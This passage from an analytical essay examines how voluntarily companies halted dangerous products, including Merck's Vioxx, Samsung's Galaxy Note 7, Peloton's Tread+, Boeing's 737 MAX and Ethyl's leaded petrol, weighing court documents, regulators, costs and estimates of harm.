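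The FDA let Celebrex stay on sale with a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind. Pfizer's decision to keep selling it has looked better since 2016, when PRECISION, a trial of about 24,000 patients, found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. Early withdrawals are hard to judge partly because a company that keeps selling a drug after one alarming trial may turn out to be right.

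### What came out in court

Merck looks much worse in the years before APPROVe, mostly because of documents that lawyers obtained after the withdrawal.

The VIGOR paper, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, left out three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The journal's editors at first assumed that the authors had learned of the three too late to include them. Then they saw a memo from July 2000, which lawyers had obtained by subpoena. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) concluded from the memo that at least two of the authors had known of all three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was submitted.

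Adding the three heart attacks raises the overall ratio only from 4.25 to 5. They make more difference among patients who had no heart condition that called for aspirin. The paper had reported no significant difference between the drugs in this group, which suggested that the danger was confined to people who should have been taking aspirin anyway. The missing cases raise the group's count from nine against four to 12 against four. The difference is still not statistically significant, but it is much less reassuring.

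The authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date they had set in advance. The editors answered that the paper did not mention this date and that the authors had kept counting stomach problems after it. The different dates made Vioxx look better on both measures.

In April 2001, Merck's own analysts pooled two of its Alzheimer's trials, counting patients by the treatment they were originally given, and found significantly more deaths on Vioxx than on placebo. Merck did not promptly tell the FDA or publish the analysis, according to *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010). The published papers on the trials called the drug "well tolerated". Merck therefore held back bad news about the drug's safety, but the analysis doesn't prove that the company knew Vioxx caused heart attacks, because most of the extra deaths were not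 from heart disease.

The published paper on another trial, ADVANTAGE, omitted some of the deaths. McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, quotes the ADVANTAGE paper's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, as saying that Merck designed, paid for and ran the trial, then wrote the initial paper and sent it to him for editing.

Merck also put pressure on doctors who raised questions about Vioxx. According to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, it complained to some of their deans and department heads, often hinting that their institutions could lose funding. Merck has denied any wrongdoing, and Michael Heinley, who worked for the company, wrote in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (2006) that any suggestion of improper conduct was "simply false".

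VIGOR was ambiguous, and a scientist who liked the drug could have honestly believed the naproxen explanation for a while. But the choices shown in these documents all made Vioxx look safer, and honest mistakes would not all have done so. Merck probably did not know for certain before September 2004 that Vioxx caused heart attacks, partly because it had not tried very hard to find out.

Merck does much better on speed. Once the cause was clear, it took seven days to act, compared with GM's 20 months.

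### Whether the danger was detectable earlier

In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how soon ordinary medical records would have revealed Vioxx's cardiovascular risk. They searched British general practice records for first heart attacks, strokes and cases of heart failure during the whole period Vioxx was on sale there, from May 1999 to September 2004. They analysed the data in two ways.

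One was a nested case–control study, which compares different people. The researchers matched each of 3,218 Vioxx users who had suffered one of these events with up to four other users of the same sex, a similar age and the same practice. Of those who fell ill, 42 percent had received a prescription in the previous three months, compared with 37.5 percent of the others. If Vioxx were harmless, the two figures should have been similar. After allowing for differences such as smoking and existing heart disease, current users had an 18 percent higher risk than people who had stopped taking the drug more than six months before.

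The other was a case-crossover study, which compares each patient with the same patient at an earlier date, so traits that stay the same, such as genes, cancel out. The researchers looked at the three months before each event and at up to four earlier three-month periods. Patients had been taking Vioxx in 42 percent of the periods just before an event and 29 percent of the earlier ones, which corresponds to an 83 percent higher risk.

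The researchers then repeated both analyses using only the data from the first year after launch, the first two years, and so on. The case-crossover study showed a significant risk after two years and the case–control study after three.

The three-year figure is probably more reliable. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a case-crossover study exaggerates the risk of a drug whose use is growing. If more people take a drug every month, a patient is more likely to be taking it in the latest period than in an earlier one, even if the drug is harmless. Vioxx was new in those two years and its use was presumably growing fast, which may be why the study found almost four times the normal risk then but less than twice over the whole period.

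The case–control study largely avoids this problem because it compares people on the same date. After two years it had already found a 48 percent higher risk, but it had too few cases to rule out chance. A Danish study using similar methods reached a similar conclusion. It found a link with heart attacks after a year and a half by one method and after three and a half years by another.

Hindsight also helped, because the researchers already knew which drug to examine and which illnesses to look for. Running the same check on 1,000 pairs of a drug and an illness it doesn't cause would produce about 25 false alarms on average.

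Vioxx had been on sale in Britain for two years by May 2001 and three years by May 2002. Merck had the VIGOR results by March 2000, so neither analysis could have given it its first warning, but both could have tested its explanation that naproxen was protective. They compared people taking Vioxx with people who had stopped, or with the same people at other times, so a protective effect of naproxen could not easily have accounted for the result. Merck could therefore have had good reason to doubt its explanation more than two years before it withdrew the drug.

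Observational studies might not have persuaded Merck. Several appeared while Vioxx was on sale, and their results conflicted. Gilmartin told PBS that such studies could only suggest what to test, and that they had once made hormone replacement therapy look good for the heart, until a randomised trial found the opposite. Jenkins and Seligman were also cautious. In April 2005 they still considered the observational evidence inconsistent for the standard 25-milligram dose, though stronger for 50 milligrams.

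### How many people Vioxx harmed

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. In the APPROVe trial, about 16 more people in every 1,000 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event on Vioxx than on the placebo. More than 80 million people worldwide took the drug. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.3 million extra events, which Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention as a possibility.

The estimate is almost certainly far too high because it assumes that all 80 million people took Vioxx for as long as the patients in APPROVe, who took it for more than two years on average. Many people took the drug only briefly, for period pain or after an injury.

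Gilmartin said that about 2 million people were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it. If that many had taken it throughout its five years and four months on the market, total use would have been about 10.7 million patient-years. APPROVe found 0.72 extra events per 100 patient-years, which would give about 77,000 extra events. This estimate is rough because the number of users changed over time and arthritis patients are often older and less healthy than the people in the trial.

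Most estimates for the United States alone are similar in size. Topol suggested 30,000 to 100,000 extra heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

The number of deaths is even less certain. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 10,000, assuming that roughly one heart attack in ten was fatal. McHenry, citing Graham's work, gives 40,000 to 60,000, which implies that a third to a half of the events were fatal. APPROVe can't resolve this because 20 deaths in total are too few to reveal a modest difference between the groups. Tens of thousands of extra heart attacks and strokes is a reasonable estimate, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise one.

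### What the withdrawal cost Merck

Merck's shares fell by nearly 27 percent on 30 September, which reduced its market value by $25 billion. The fall was more than twice the average in the 1984 study of share prices for companies that withdrew a drug or medical product indefinitely. The $25 billion equalled ten years of Vioxx sales, so investors must also have expected lawsuits or wider damage to the company.

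Vioxx was a core product. An analyst quoted by CNN/Money called it one of Merck's five key drugs. Merck had forecast 2004 earnings of $3.11 to $3.17 a share, and it now expected the withdrawal to reduce them by 50 to 60 cents, even though only three months of the year remained.

Patients had sued Merck before the withdrawal, and shareholders had filed a fraud case in November 2003. By mid-November 2004 the company faced more than 400 lawsuits over the drug, and three years later it faced about 27,000. As with Baycol, most of the claims came after the company had announced the danger. In August 2005 the first jury to decide a Vioxx case awarded a Texas widow $253 million, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. Merck fought the cases one at a time and won most of the trials.

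In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' claims. In 2011 it paid $950 million to end a federal investigation and pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Shareholders received $830 million in a settlement announced in 2016. The three payments total about $6.6 billion, roughly a quarter of the market value Merck had lost in a day.

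Merck may still have gained financially by waiting. At the 2003 rate, Vioxx would have brought in about $11 billion between the VIGOR results and the withdrawal. If Merck kept more than 60 cents of each dollar after making and promoting the drug, which is plausible for a patented pill, it earned more from the extra years than the $6.6 billion it paid in all three settlements. This estimate leaves out legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, but it attributes the full $6.6 billion to the delay, although Merck would have owed some of that even if it had stopped selling Vioxx in 2000.

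The case therefore gives little support to the idea that markets and courts make companies act in time. The earlier trial results had hurt sales of Vioxx, but the drug still brought in $2.5 billion a year. Merck kept selling it despite facing lawsuits, and the heaviest penalties came after the withdrawal. The courts were much more useful for finding out afterwards what Merck had known.

### Where Vioxx falls on the scale of compulsion

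No law or official demand made Merck withdraw Vioxx, so degrees 1 and 2 do not apply. Degree 3 is harder to rule out, because patients and shareholders were already suing. But Merck had kept selling the drug despite those lawsuits, until the evidence changed in the last week of September 2004.

Degree 4 fits best, though degree 5 is also defensible. Merck was about to give the FDA the results of a trial in which Vioxx had nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. It could expect many more lawsuits if it kept selling the drug, and it could not be sure that the FDA would accept a new label instead of a withdrawal. But Merck thought a new label would be enough, and the FDA later accepted one for Celebrex, so the agency might never have demanded a withdrawal. In either case, outsiders did not force Merck to withdraw Vioxx.

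The scale covers only halts, and Merck made none in the preceding four and a half years. Its main concession on safety was the label change of April 2002, which came after an FDA committee had reviewed VIGOR and the agency had objected to Merck's advertising. That change would be about degree 2 if the scale also covered warnings. Merck behaved much as the claim predicts in this period, since it defended one of its most profitable drugs for as long as the evidence allowed another explanation.

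## Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 and Peloton's treadmill

Samsung is the other company cited for the claim that only outsiders make companies withdraw products. It stopped selling its Galaxy Note 7 phone twice in 2016, in September and October, and the claim fits October much better than September. The phone's danger was obvious without a clinical trial because it caught fire. The treadmill sold by Peloton, an American maker of exercise machines, was also physically dangerous because it pulled children underneath, but Peloton kept selling it for more than two years after the first reports.

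### Two weeks from launch to halt

Samsung launched the Note 7 on 19 August 2016, at $850 to $890 in the United States. It had been releasing its main phones about a month earlier than before to beat rivals such as Apple, as Toh reported in *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple* (2016). Within days, people posted pictures of charred Note 7s online. On 2 September Samsung halted sales in ten markets, including the United States, and promised to replace the phones it had sold there.

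Samsung reported 35 cases worldwide among the roughly 2.5 million phones it had made, or about one known failure in every 71,000 phones. Companies had recalled batteries over lower failure rates. *Looking Deeper into the Galaxy (Note 7)* (Loveridge, Remy and colleagues, 2018) mentions a 2006 recall of almost six million laptop batteries over a failure rate of one in 200,000.

No authority had publicly asked Samsung to stop. Consumerist's *The Inside Story Of How Samsung Botched The Galaxy Note 7 Recall* (2016) reports that customers and mobile carriers, which sell most Americans their phones, were pressing the company to act. People inside Samsung disagreed about how serious the problem was, and some suspected that the fires were fake. Engadget's *Samsung's hurried Galaxy Note 7 recall doomed the phone*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Koh Dong-jin, the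 head of the mobile business, wanted to recall the phones quickly despite incomplete evidence. Lee Jae-yong, the vice chairman and heir to the company, agreed.

Samsung bought Note 7 batteries from two suppliers, one of them its affiliate Samsung SDI. Scans of some of the faulty phones showed an unexplained bulge in the SDI batteries but not in the other supplier's. On this evidence, Samsung decided to replace phones containing SDI batteries with new Note 7s containing the other supplier's. It left out China because phones there already had a different battery.

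Samsung expected to begin the replacements in about two weeks and then resume sales, so the halt looked affordable. Fortune (2016) reported an estimate by the bank Credit Suisse that a recall or long delay would cost 1.5 trillion won ($1.34 billion) in the "absolute worst case". Samsung's mobile division had earned about 8 trillion won in the first half of that year, more than half of the company's operating profit, and more fires could have damaged sales of all Samsung's phones. People who trust markets expect a well-run company to make this kind of calculation, and Samsung made it within two weeks of the launch.

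### Going around the regulator

Samsung started its American exchange programme without the CPSC, which oversees phones. Federal law forbids anyone to sell a product that a company has recalled in consultation with the CPSC, but the ban doesn't cover products in a company's private exchange programme. So shops and individuals could still legally sell the affected phones for almost two weeks.

On 2 September, Samsung also didn't tell owners to stop using their phones, and it offered Americans replacements but no refunds, as Bailey and Anderson reported in *US regulators* (2016). On 9 September, the CPSC told owners to switch their phones off. Samsung then gave the same advice and agreed to hold back new Note 7s until the agency finished its review.

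The formal recall on 15 September covered about a million phones, 97 percent of the Note 7s sold in the United States, and let owners choose a refund. The agency's chairman, Elliot Kaye, dismissed the idea that a company could manage such a recall alone.

It seems unlikely that the CPSC would have found the real cause if Samsung had involved it sooner, though some American lawmakers suspected it might have, according to *Failure to engage regulators early may have doomed smartphone* (Electronic Design, 2016). *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (CPSC, 2016) listed "a new Galaxy Note7 with a different battery" among the remedies, so the agency had accepted Samsung's diagnosis. It also had far fewer engineers. Samsung put more people on this one investigation than the CPSC employed altogether, according to *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*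 (2017). The agency's main contribution was getting dangerous phones switched off and stopping people from reselling them.

### The replacement phones

Customers still trusted the Note 7. *Here's a Timeline of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 Smartphone Troubles* (Samuelson, 2016) cites a report that owners in the United States and South Korea had exchanged about 60 percent of the affected phones, and that about 90 percent of those owners had chosen another Note 7.

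Then the replacement phones began to overheat too. When two Californians complained that theirs had become very hot, Samsung replied that "temperature fluctuations" could occur and were not a safety risk. On 5 October a Note 7 started smoking aboard a Southwest Airlines plane in Louisville, Kentucky, and the passengers had to get off. Its owner said it was a replacement. Within days AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon stopped handing out new Note 7s.

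On 10 October Samsung asked carriers and shops worldwide to stop all sales and exchanges. It described the change at its factories as a temporary adjustment and promised more information within a month. A day later it ended production permanently.

Figures that Samsung released later that month show how little the exchange had achieved (Lee, 2016, *Samsung Galaxy Note 7 troubles, by the numbers*).

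| | Original phones | Replacement phones |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that reached customers | 1.59 million | 1.47 million |
| Reports of overheating | 220 | 119 |
| Cases that Samsung traced to the phone or battery | 85 | 55 |
| Traced cases per 100,000 phones | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Americans had been using the replacement phones for only about three weeks when Samsung stopped the exchange, so the replacements may well have been as dangerous as the original phones.

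### Two faults in two batteries

Samsung admitted in October that it "did not correctly identify the issue the first time", as Weiss reported in *Samsung Still Doesn't Know Reasons for Note7 Smartphone Fires* (2016). It then had 700 engineers test more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. It also hired three outside organisations, including the engineering firm Exponent, and announced the results in January 2017.

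A lithium-ion battery has two electrodes with a thin insulating film between them. If the electrodes touch, the battery short-circuits and heats up, which can set off chemical reactions that end in a fire. White (2017), in *Samsung Recall Support Note7 Investigation Root Cause Analysis*, presented Exponent's findings, which describe a different fault for each supplier:

- In the batteries that had prompted the first recall, the outer pouch was too small for its contents, which damaged the negative electrode at one corner. Every cell that Samsung and Exponent examined from this supplier had the damage.
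- In the replacement batteries, poor welding had left sharp points of metal, some of them tall enough to reach the opposite electrode. Some cells also lacked a piece of protective tape.

Exponent was working for Samsung, but other researchers have partly confirmed its account. Loveridge and colleagues at Warwick University took apart a Note 7 battery and found folded electrode corners that matched the first fault. They also found cracked electrode coatings and an unusually thin insulating film.

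Samsung was right in September that the SDI batteries had a serious fault, but wrong to conclude that phones with the second supplier's batteries would be safe. Its engineers may not have been careless in examining those batteries, because Exponent found nothing wrong with the early ones either. The welding fault appeared only in cells that the supplier made later, perhaps because it suddenly had to produce so many more.

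Samsung could still have avoided the second round of fires. Ezra Gottheil, an analyst quoted by Weiss, thought it should have given customers a different phone until it was sure of the cause. Samsung already had the Galaxy S7 on sale. But another analyst, Jan Dawson, pointed out that critics were attacking Samsung both for acting too slowly and for jumping to conclusions. When a company has to stop selling a product quickly, it often won't understand the fault yet, but it can wait until it does before selling the product again.

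### Why Samsung had little choice in October

By 10 October Samsung could hardly have kept selling the Note 7 in the United States, because the main carriers had stopped supplying it. Verizon was already planning to promote iPhones and Google's new Pixel for the Christmas season instead. The CPSC was investigating fires in several states. Toh reported in *Samsung Discontinues the Galaxy Note 7 Over Fire Concerns* (2016) that aviation authorities in the United States and South Korea were telling passengers not to use or charge the phone on board.

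Samsung also couldn't explain the new fires, so it didn't know what to repair. It might have paused the model for a few months while it investigated, as it seemed to intend on 10 October. But its shares fell 8 percent the next day, cutting its market value by nearly $20 billion, and few customers would have trusted a third version.

The US government banned the Note 7 from all flights from 15 October. This was the best-known official measure, but it came four days after Samsung had ended production, too late to force that decision. Two days before the ban, Samsung and the CPSC had extended the American recall to all 1.9 million Note 7s. The new notice listed 96 reports of overheating, including 23 since the September recall. The September notice had listed 92, so someone must have removed about 19 of the earlier reports. The number of burns also fell, from 26 to 13. The people at Samsung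 who doubted some of the early reports may therefore have been right, although most of those reports remained in the count.

The Note 7 cost Samsung $5.3 billion in operating profit, about four times Credit Suisse's worst-case estimate, but the company could absorb the loss. In January 2017, its share price reached a record high and it expected its best quarterly profit in more than three years because of strong computer chip sales, according to Fortune's *Samsung Explains Why Its Galaxy Note 7 Smartphones Kept Bursting Into Flames* (2017). Samsung also got nearly all the phones back. Kaye put the American response rate at 97 percent, whereas the rate for consumer products is often below 10 percent.

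### Peloton's two years of reports

Peloton began selling the treadmill later called the Tread+ in 2018. Its slatted belt could catch people, pets and objects and pull them under the rear. Customers began reporting such incidents to Peloton that December. The law required Peloton to tell the CPSC immediately, but by the time it did, it had more than 150 reports, including the death of a child and 13 injuries, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023).

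Peloton made the child's death public in March 2021. The CPSC investigated and asked for a recall, but Peloton refused. On 17 April the CPSC (2021) issued its own public warning, urging families with small children or pets to stop using the machine. It knew of 39 incidents by then. At least one had apparently happened while a parent was running on the treadmill, so locking the machine after use would not have prevented it.

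Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". It said the Tread+ met the relevant safety standards and was safe if owners followed the instructions, which told them to keep children away. Owners who obeyed the CPSC were left with an expensive machine they couldn't use. Fortune (2021) noted that the warning, unlike a recall, did not entitle them to a refund or a repair.

Peloton gave in 18 days later, on 5 May, agreeing to stop selling the Tread+ and refund the full price. It also recalled a smaller model, the Tread, because its screen could fall off. The CPSC's acting chairman, Robert Adler, said the agreement had taken "weeks of intense negotiation". Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, apologised in the joint announcement (Peloton, 2021) and said the company had "made a mistake" in its first response to the agency's request.

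In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of $19,065,000. Most of the case concerned its late report, but the CPSC also accused it of delivering 38 of the treadmills after the recall. The two violations allowed the agency to demand more than the legal maximum for one.

The penalty was large by the CPSC's standards, but it may not have made the delay unprofitable. Peloton sold the Tread+ for 29 months after reports began, so the penalty works out at about $660,000 a month, or the price of about 160 treadmills at roughly $4,000 each. Peloton did not know at the start how serious the problem was, and it also had to pay for refunds. But a manager who weighed only the likely penalty against another month of sales would have had little reason to hurry.

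### What the CPSC may publish

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limited what the CPSC could say publicly about the Tread+. The restrictions apply when people could identify a product's maker from the information. The agency normally has to send the company the information at least 15 days before publishing it, consider the company's comments, and take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. If the company still objects, it can ask a court to block publication.

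The rules are stricter for what a company itself reports about a possible defect. The CPSC can generally publish such a report only if the company agrees, if the agency has begun formal proceedings or accepted a settlement, or if the Commission finds that public health and safety require it. Consumer Reports writes that, in practice, the agency usually needs the company's permission and then has to negotiate the wording.

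The Commission found that public health and safety required a quick warning about the Tread+, but Section 6(b) still obliged it to include the company's comments. The official warning therefore ended with Peloton's assurance that the treadmill was safe.

Supporters of the rule say it keeps the agency from unfairly ruining a company's reputation. Audi's case suggests this can happen, since it lost sales over accelerations that investigators later blamed on drivers. But the rule can also keep customers from learning about a real danger. Consumer Reports, which campaigns against it, cites the Rock 'n Play, a sloping baby sleeper made by Fisher-Price. The company and the CPSC had known for years that babies had died in it. Fisher-Price recalled almost 5 million of them in April 2019, only after Consumer Reports had linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths. Shortly before the recall, the company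 had said it did not believe the product had caused any of the deaths.

Kaye, by then an ordinary commissioner, said that people die because of section 6(b). He may be right, but the sleeper case doesn't prove it, because the CPSC could also have used its power to order a recall.

The rule also makes it harder to tell whether a company acted freely. Because Peloton refused at first, the public learned that the CPSC had asked for the Tread+ recall.

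### How voluntary each step was

| Step | Degree of compulsion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's first sales halt, 2 September 2016 | 4 | Its own scans, with official action likely to follow |
| Formal US recall of the Note 7, 15 September | 2 | The CPSC took over and obtained refunds |
| Samsung's second halt and the end of production, 10–11 October | 3 | The carriers had stopped supplying the phone |
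| Wider US recall of the Note 7, 13 October | 2 | Agreement with the CPSC |
| Peloton's sales halt and recall, 5 May 2021 | 2 | The CPSC had asked for a recall and warned the public |

The flight ban was a legal order, but it bound passengers and airlines and did not make Samsung stop anything.

Samsung's first halt is the hardest to classify. Customers and carriers were already complaining, so degree 3 is defensible. But the pressure was much weaker than in the Tylenol case in 1982, when a city had banned the capsules and sales had collapsed. Demand for the Note 7 exceeded supply at its launch, and most owners later asked for another one. Carriers had not yet stopped selling it, as they did in October. It is therefore fair to say that Samsung ended the Note 7 only when forced, but not that it was forced into the first halt.

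### Why Peloton took so much longer

Both products caused injuries that were easy to trace, unlike a drug that makes heart attacks more common. The Note 7's failures were also public. Phones burned in cars and on a plane, and owners posted pictures. Tread+ accidents happened in private homes, and families reported them to Peloton, so only Peloton saw how many there were. When the CPSC warned the public about 39 incidents, Peloton probably already knew of far more.

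Peloton could also blame its customers. Someone whose phone catches fire on a bedside table has done nothing wrong, but a parent who lets a toddler near a moving treadmill has ignored the instructions. Fisher-Price used a similar defence for its sleeper. Managers can make this argument sincerely, and it lets them attribute each new report to a careless family instead of treating it as evidence about the machine.

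Samsung found it easier to stop selling the Note 7 in September because it believed it already had a safe battery to fix the phone. It expected to lose a few weeks of sales and then resume selling it. Because of the same belief, it gave customers more than a million faulty replacements. Peloton was still working on changes to the Tread+ when it recalled the machine, so the recall meant giving up the product for an unknown time.

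Samsung stopped much sooner than Peloton, even though phones supplied more than half of Samsung's profit and Peloton was mainly known for its exercise bikes. The amount of money at stake therefore does not explain the difference. Samsung may have acted quickly because it had so many other phones to protect. It could also offer Note 7 owners a Galaxy S7, and Peloton could go on selling bikes, so neither company had to give up the business it depended on.

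## Products on which a company or industry depends

Some companies depend much more on a single product than Samsung or Peloton did. The 737 MAX made up most of Boeing's unfilled orders, and the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation existed to sell a lead additive for petrol. If profit keeps dangerous products on sale, such companies should be the slowest to stop selling them. Companies whose rivals sell the same product should be slow too, as DuPont was with the gases in refrigerators and spray cans. Famous cases like these show what it took to make each company stop, but not how often companies are slow to do so.

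### Two crashes and an unfinished software fix

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure from Airbus, its only large rival. In 2011 American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of Airbus's new A320neo jets. Boeing responded by putting bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the plane behaved close to a stall, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty reading could send a healthy aircraft into a dive.

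Boeing left the MCAS software out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a commercial reason to play down the differences from older 737s. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, a House investigation later accused Boeing of concealing the software from pilots and withholding crucial information from the FAA. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

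On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Within ten days Boeing and the FAA told pilots what to do if the nose kept dropping. Boeing began rewriting the software, but it did not propose grounding the plane in the meantime. In late November the company assured passengers that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown.

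The software was still not ready on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people.

### Who grounded the 737 MAX

The next day, China ordered its airlines, which operated about a quarter of the 387 MAX planes in service, to stop flying them. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, followed on 12 March with its *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019). The FAA said that day that it had "no basis" to ground the plane, but grounded it a day later, according to Airwise's *US Grounds All Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019). By then more than 40 countries had acted, MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets* reported. The FAA (2019) explained that new information had revealed similarities between the two crashes.

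Boeing also recommended a suspension on 13 March. In a statement quoted by Business Jet Traveler, it still expressed "full confidence" in the plane and said it was acting partly to reassure the flying public. A day earlier, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had telephoned President Trump to argue that the MAX was safe. The recommendation is therefore very weak evidence that Boeing would have stopped on its own. The FAA's order in effect stopped deliveries too, so the halt belongs at degree 1.

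Boeing kept building the MAX for another ten months, but cut production from 52 to 42 a month. By December 2019 it had about 400 finished planes in storage. That month the FAA told Muilenburg that his hopes for a quick return were unrealistic. Boeing then announced it would stop production in January, and dismissed Muilenburg a week later. It resumed production in May 2020.

### What an earlier halt would have cost

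In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost $18.6 billion, of which $8.3 billion was compensation for airlines and the rest was extra production costs. At the time, Boeing expected the plane to return in the middle of the year, after about 15 months on the ground, which works out to roughly $1.2 billion a month. At that rate, a five-month halt after the first crash would have cost about $6 billion.

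In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, a fleet of 4,800 of the planes would have about 15 fatal crashes in 45 years, or one every three years. Fewer than a tenth of that number were flying at the time. On these figures, the chance of another crash while Boeing spent five months on the software was only about 1 percent. A 1 percent chance of losing $18.6 billion is an expected loss of $186 million, far less than $6 billion. A company that believed the estimate and followed the decision rule would have kept the plane flying.

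The estimate was badly wrong. The MAX had two fatal crashes in about 500,000 flights, an accident rate about 20 times that of earlier 737s. Boeing therefore seems to have delayed partly because it failed to recognise the danger. But a crash so early in a new aircraft's life was a strong warning sign, and Boeing knew more about MCAS than anyone else.

### The plane's return and the criminal case

The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, 20 months after issuing it. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* required airlines to have the planes fixed, retrain their pilots and carry out maintenance before flying the MAX again. Boeing had repeatedly predicted an earlier return. During the extended review, engineers also found faults unrelated to MCAS, including wiring that could short-circuit. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

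Most customers waited for the plane. Airbus had already sold several years of its production, so an airline that cancelled its order might have had to wait years for an Airbus instead.

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the US government by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. They agreed to defer the case if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of which went to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million of that total. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company offered to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

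In a third agreement in May 2025, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety measures, and prosecutors asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and would have no independent monitor. O'Connor granted the request that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge. Boeing will avoid prosecution as long as it keeps to the agreement, according to ch-aviation.

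### Ethyl's thirteen-month pause

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stops petrol engines from "knocking", a rattle that occurs when fuel burns too abruptly. Preventing knocking let carmakers build more powerful and efficient engines. One part in about 1,300 parts of petrol was enough, and cost about a cent a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn $36 million a year, according to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005). Leaded petrol went on sale that February. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. DuPont manufactured most of it.

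The concentrated additive was extremely poisonous to the people who made it. In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died within days. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Workers had already died at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the sale of leaded petrol. The federal government had no power to ban it, but in April 1925 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, announced a national conference on the question.

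Ethyl's directors voted on 5 May to stop selling the additive. Its president, Earle Webb, later told the conference that they had acted "without any pressure whatsoever". This is hard to believe, because newspapers were calling the product "looney gas" and large cities had banned it. The pause fits degree 3. Rosner and Markowitz date it to the end of the conference, but *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) gives 5 May, which means that Ethyl stopped before the conference could ask it to.

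The conference met in Washington on 20 May. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would make the world's oil last longer. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on lead poisoning, accepted that a company might control conditions in a factory, but asked how anyone could control them across the country.

The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records a long argument over the closing resolution. A New York health official proposed that experts study the danger and that sales stay suspended until they reported. Howard was inclined to agree that sales should stop, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference taking such action. Webb complained that this would put Ethyl in the position of "being forced to do something which we would voluntarily do". The conference gave way, and its final resolution asked Cumming to appoint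 a committee of seven. It also endorsed Ethyl's decision to suspend sales temporarily, but set no condition for resuming them.

The committee had about seven months and arranged examinations of 252 men in Ohio, 134 of whom drove cars on leaded petrol or worked where it was used. None could have been exposed to it for even three years, because it had been on sale only since 1923. In January 1926 the committee, Howell and colleagues, concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol if proper regulations controlled it. They warned that wider use might be more dangerous, and that even the small amounts of lead stored in the men's bodies might eventually cause chronic disease. They asked for public money to continue the investigation.

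Ethyl began selling leaded petrol again on 1 June 1926 in 24 states, and within a year motorists could buy it throughout the country. By then the company had run up a deficit of about $3 million, equal to one month of the profit Midgley had predicted.

### How the pause strengthened leaded petrol

The pause led Ethyl to accept a limit on the amount of lead in each gallon, and refineries to adopt equipment that kept workers away from the concentrated additive. These changes dealt with the danger that had caused the scandal, but did much less about the lead in exhaust fumes, which would reach far more people in much smaller doses.

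Before the pause, Ethyl was selling a known poison whose effects on the public nobody had properly studied. After the committee's report, it could cite an official finding, which anyone who wanted a ban had to overturn. The study was too short to detect slow poisoning, but its failure to find any helped keep leaded petrol on sale for decades.

The government never funded the long investigation that the committee had requested, so Ethyl paid for the research. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical director, led much of it. He argued that some lead in the body was natural and that exposure below a threshold was harmless. Kovarik reports that doctors used Kehoe's threshold for adults, 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, until 1980.

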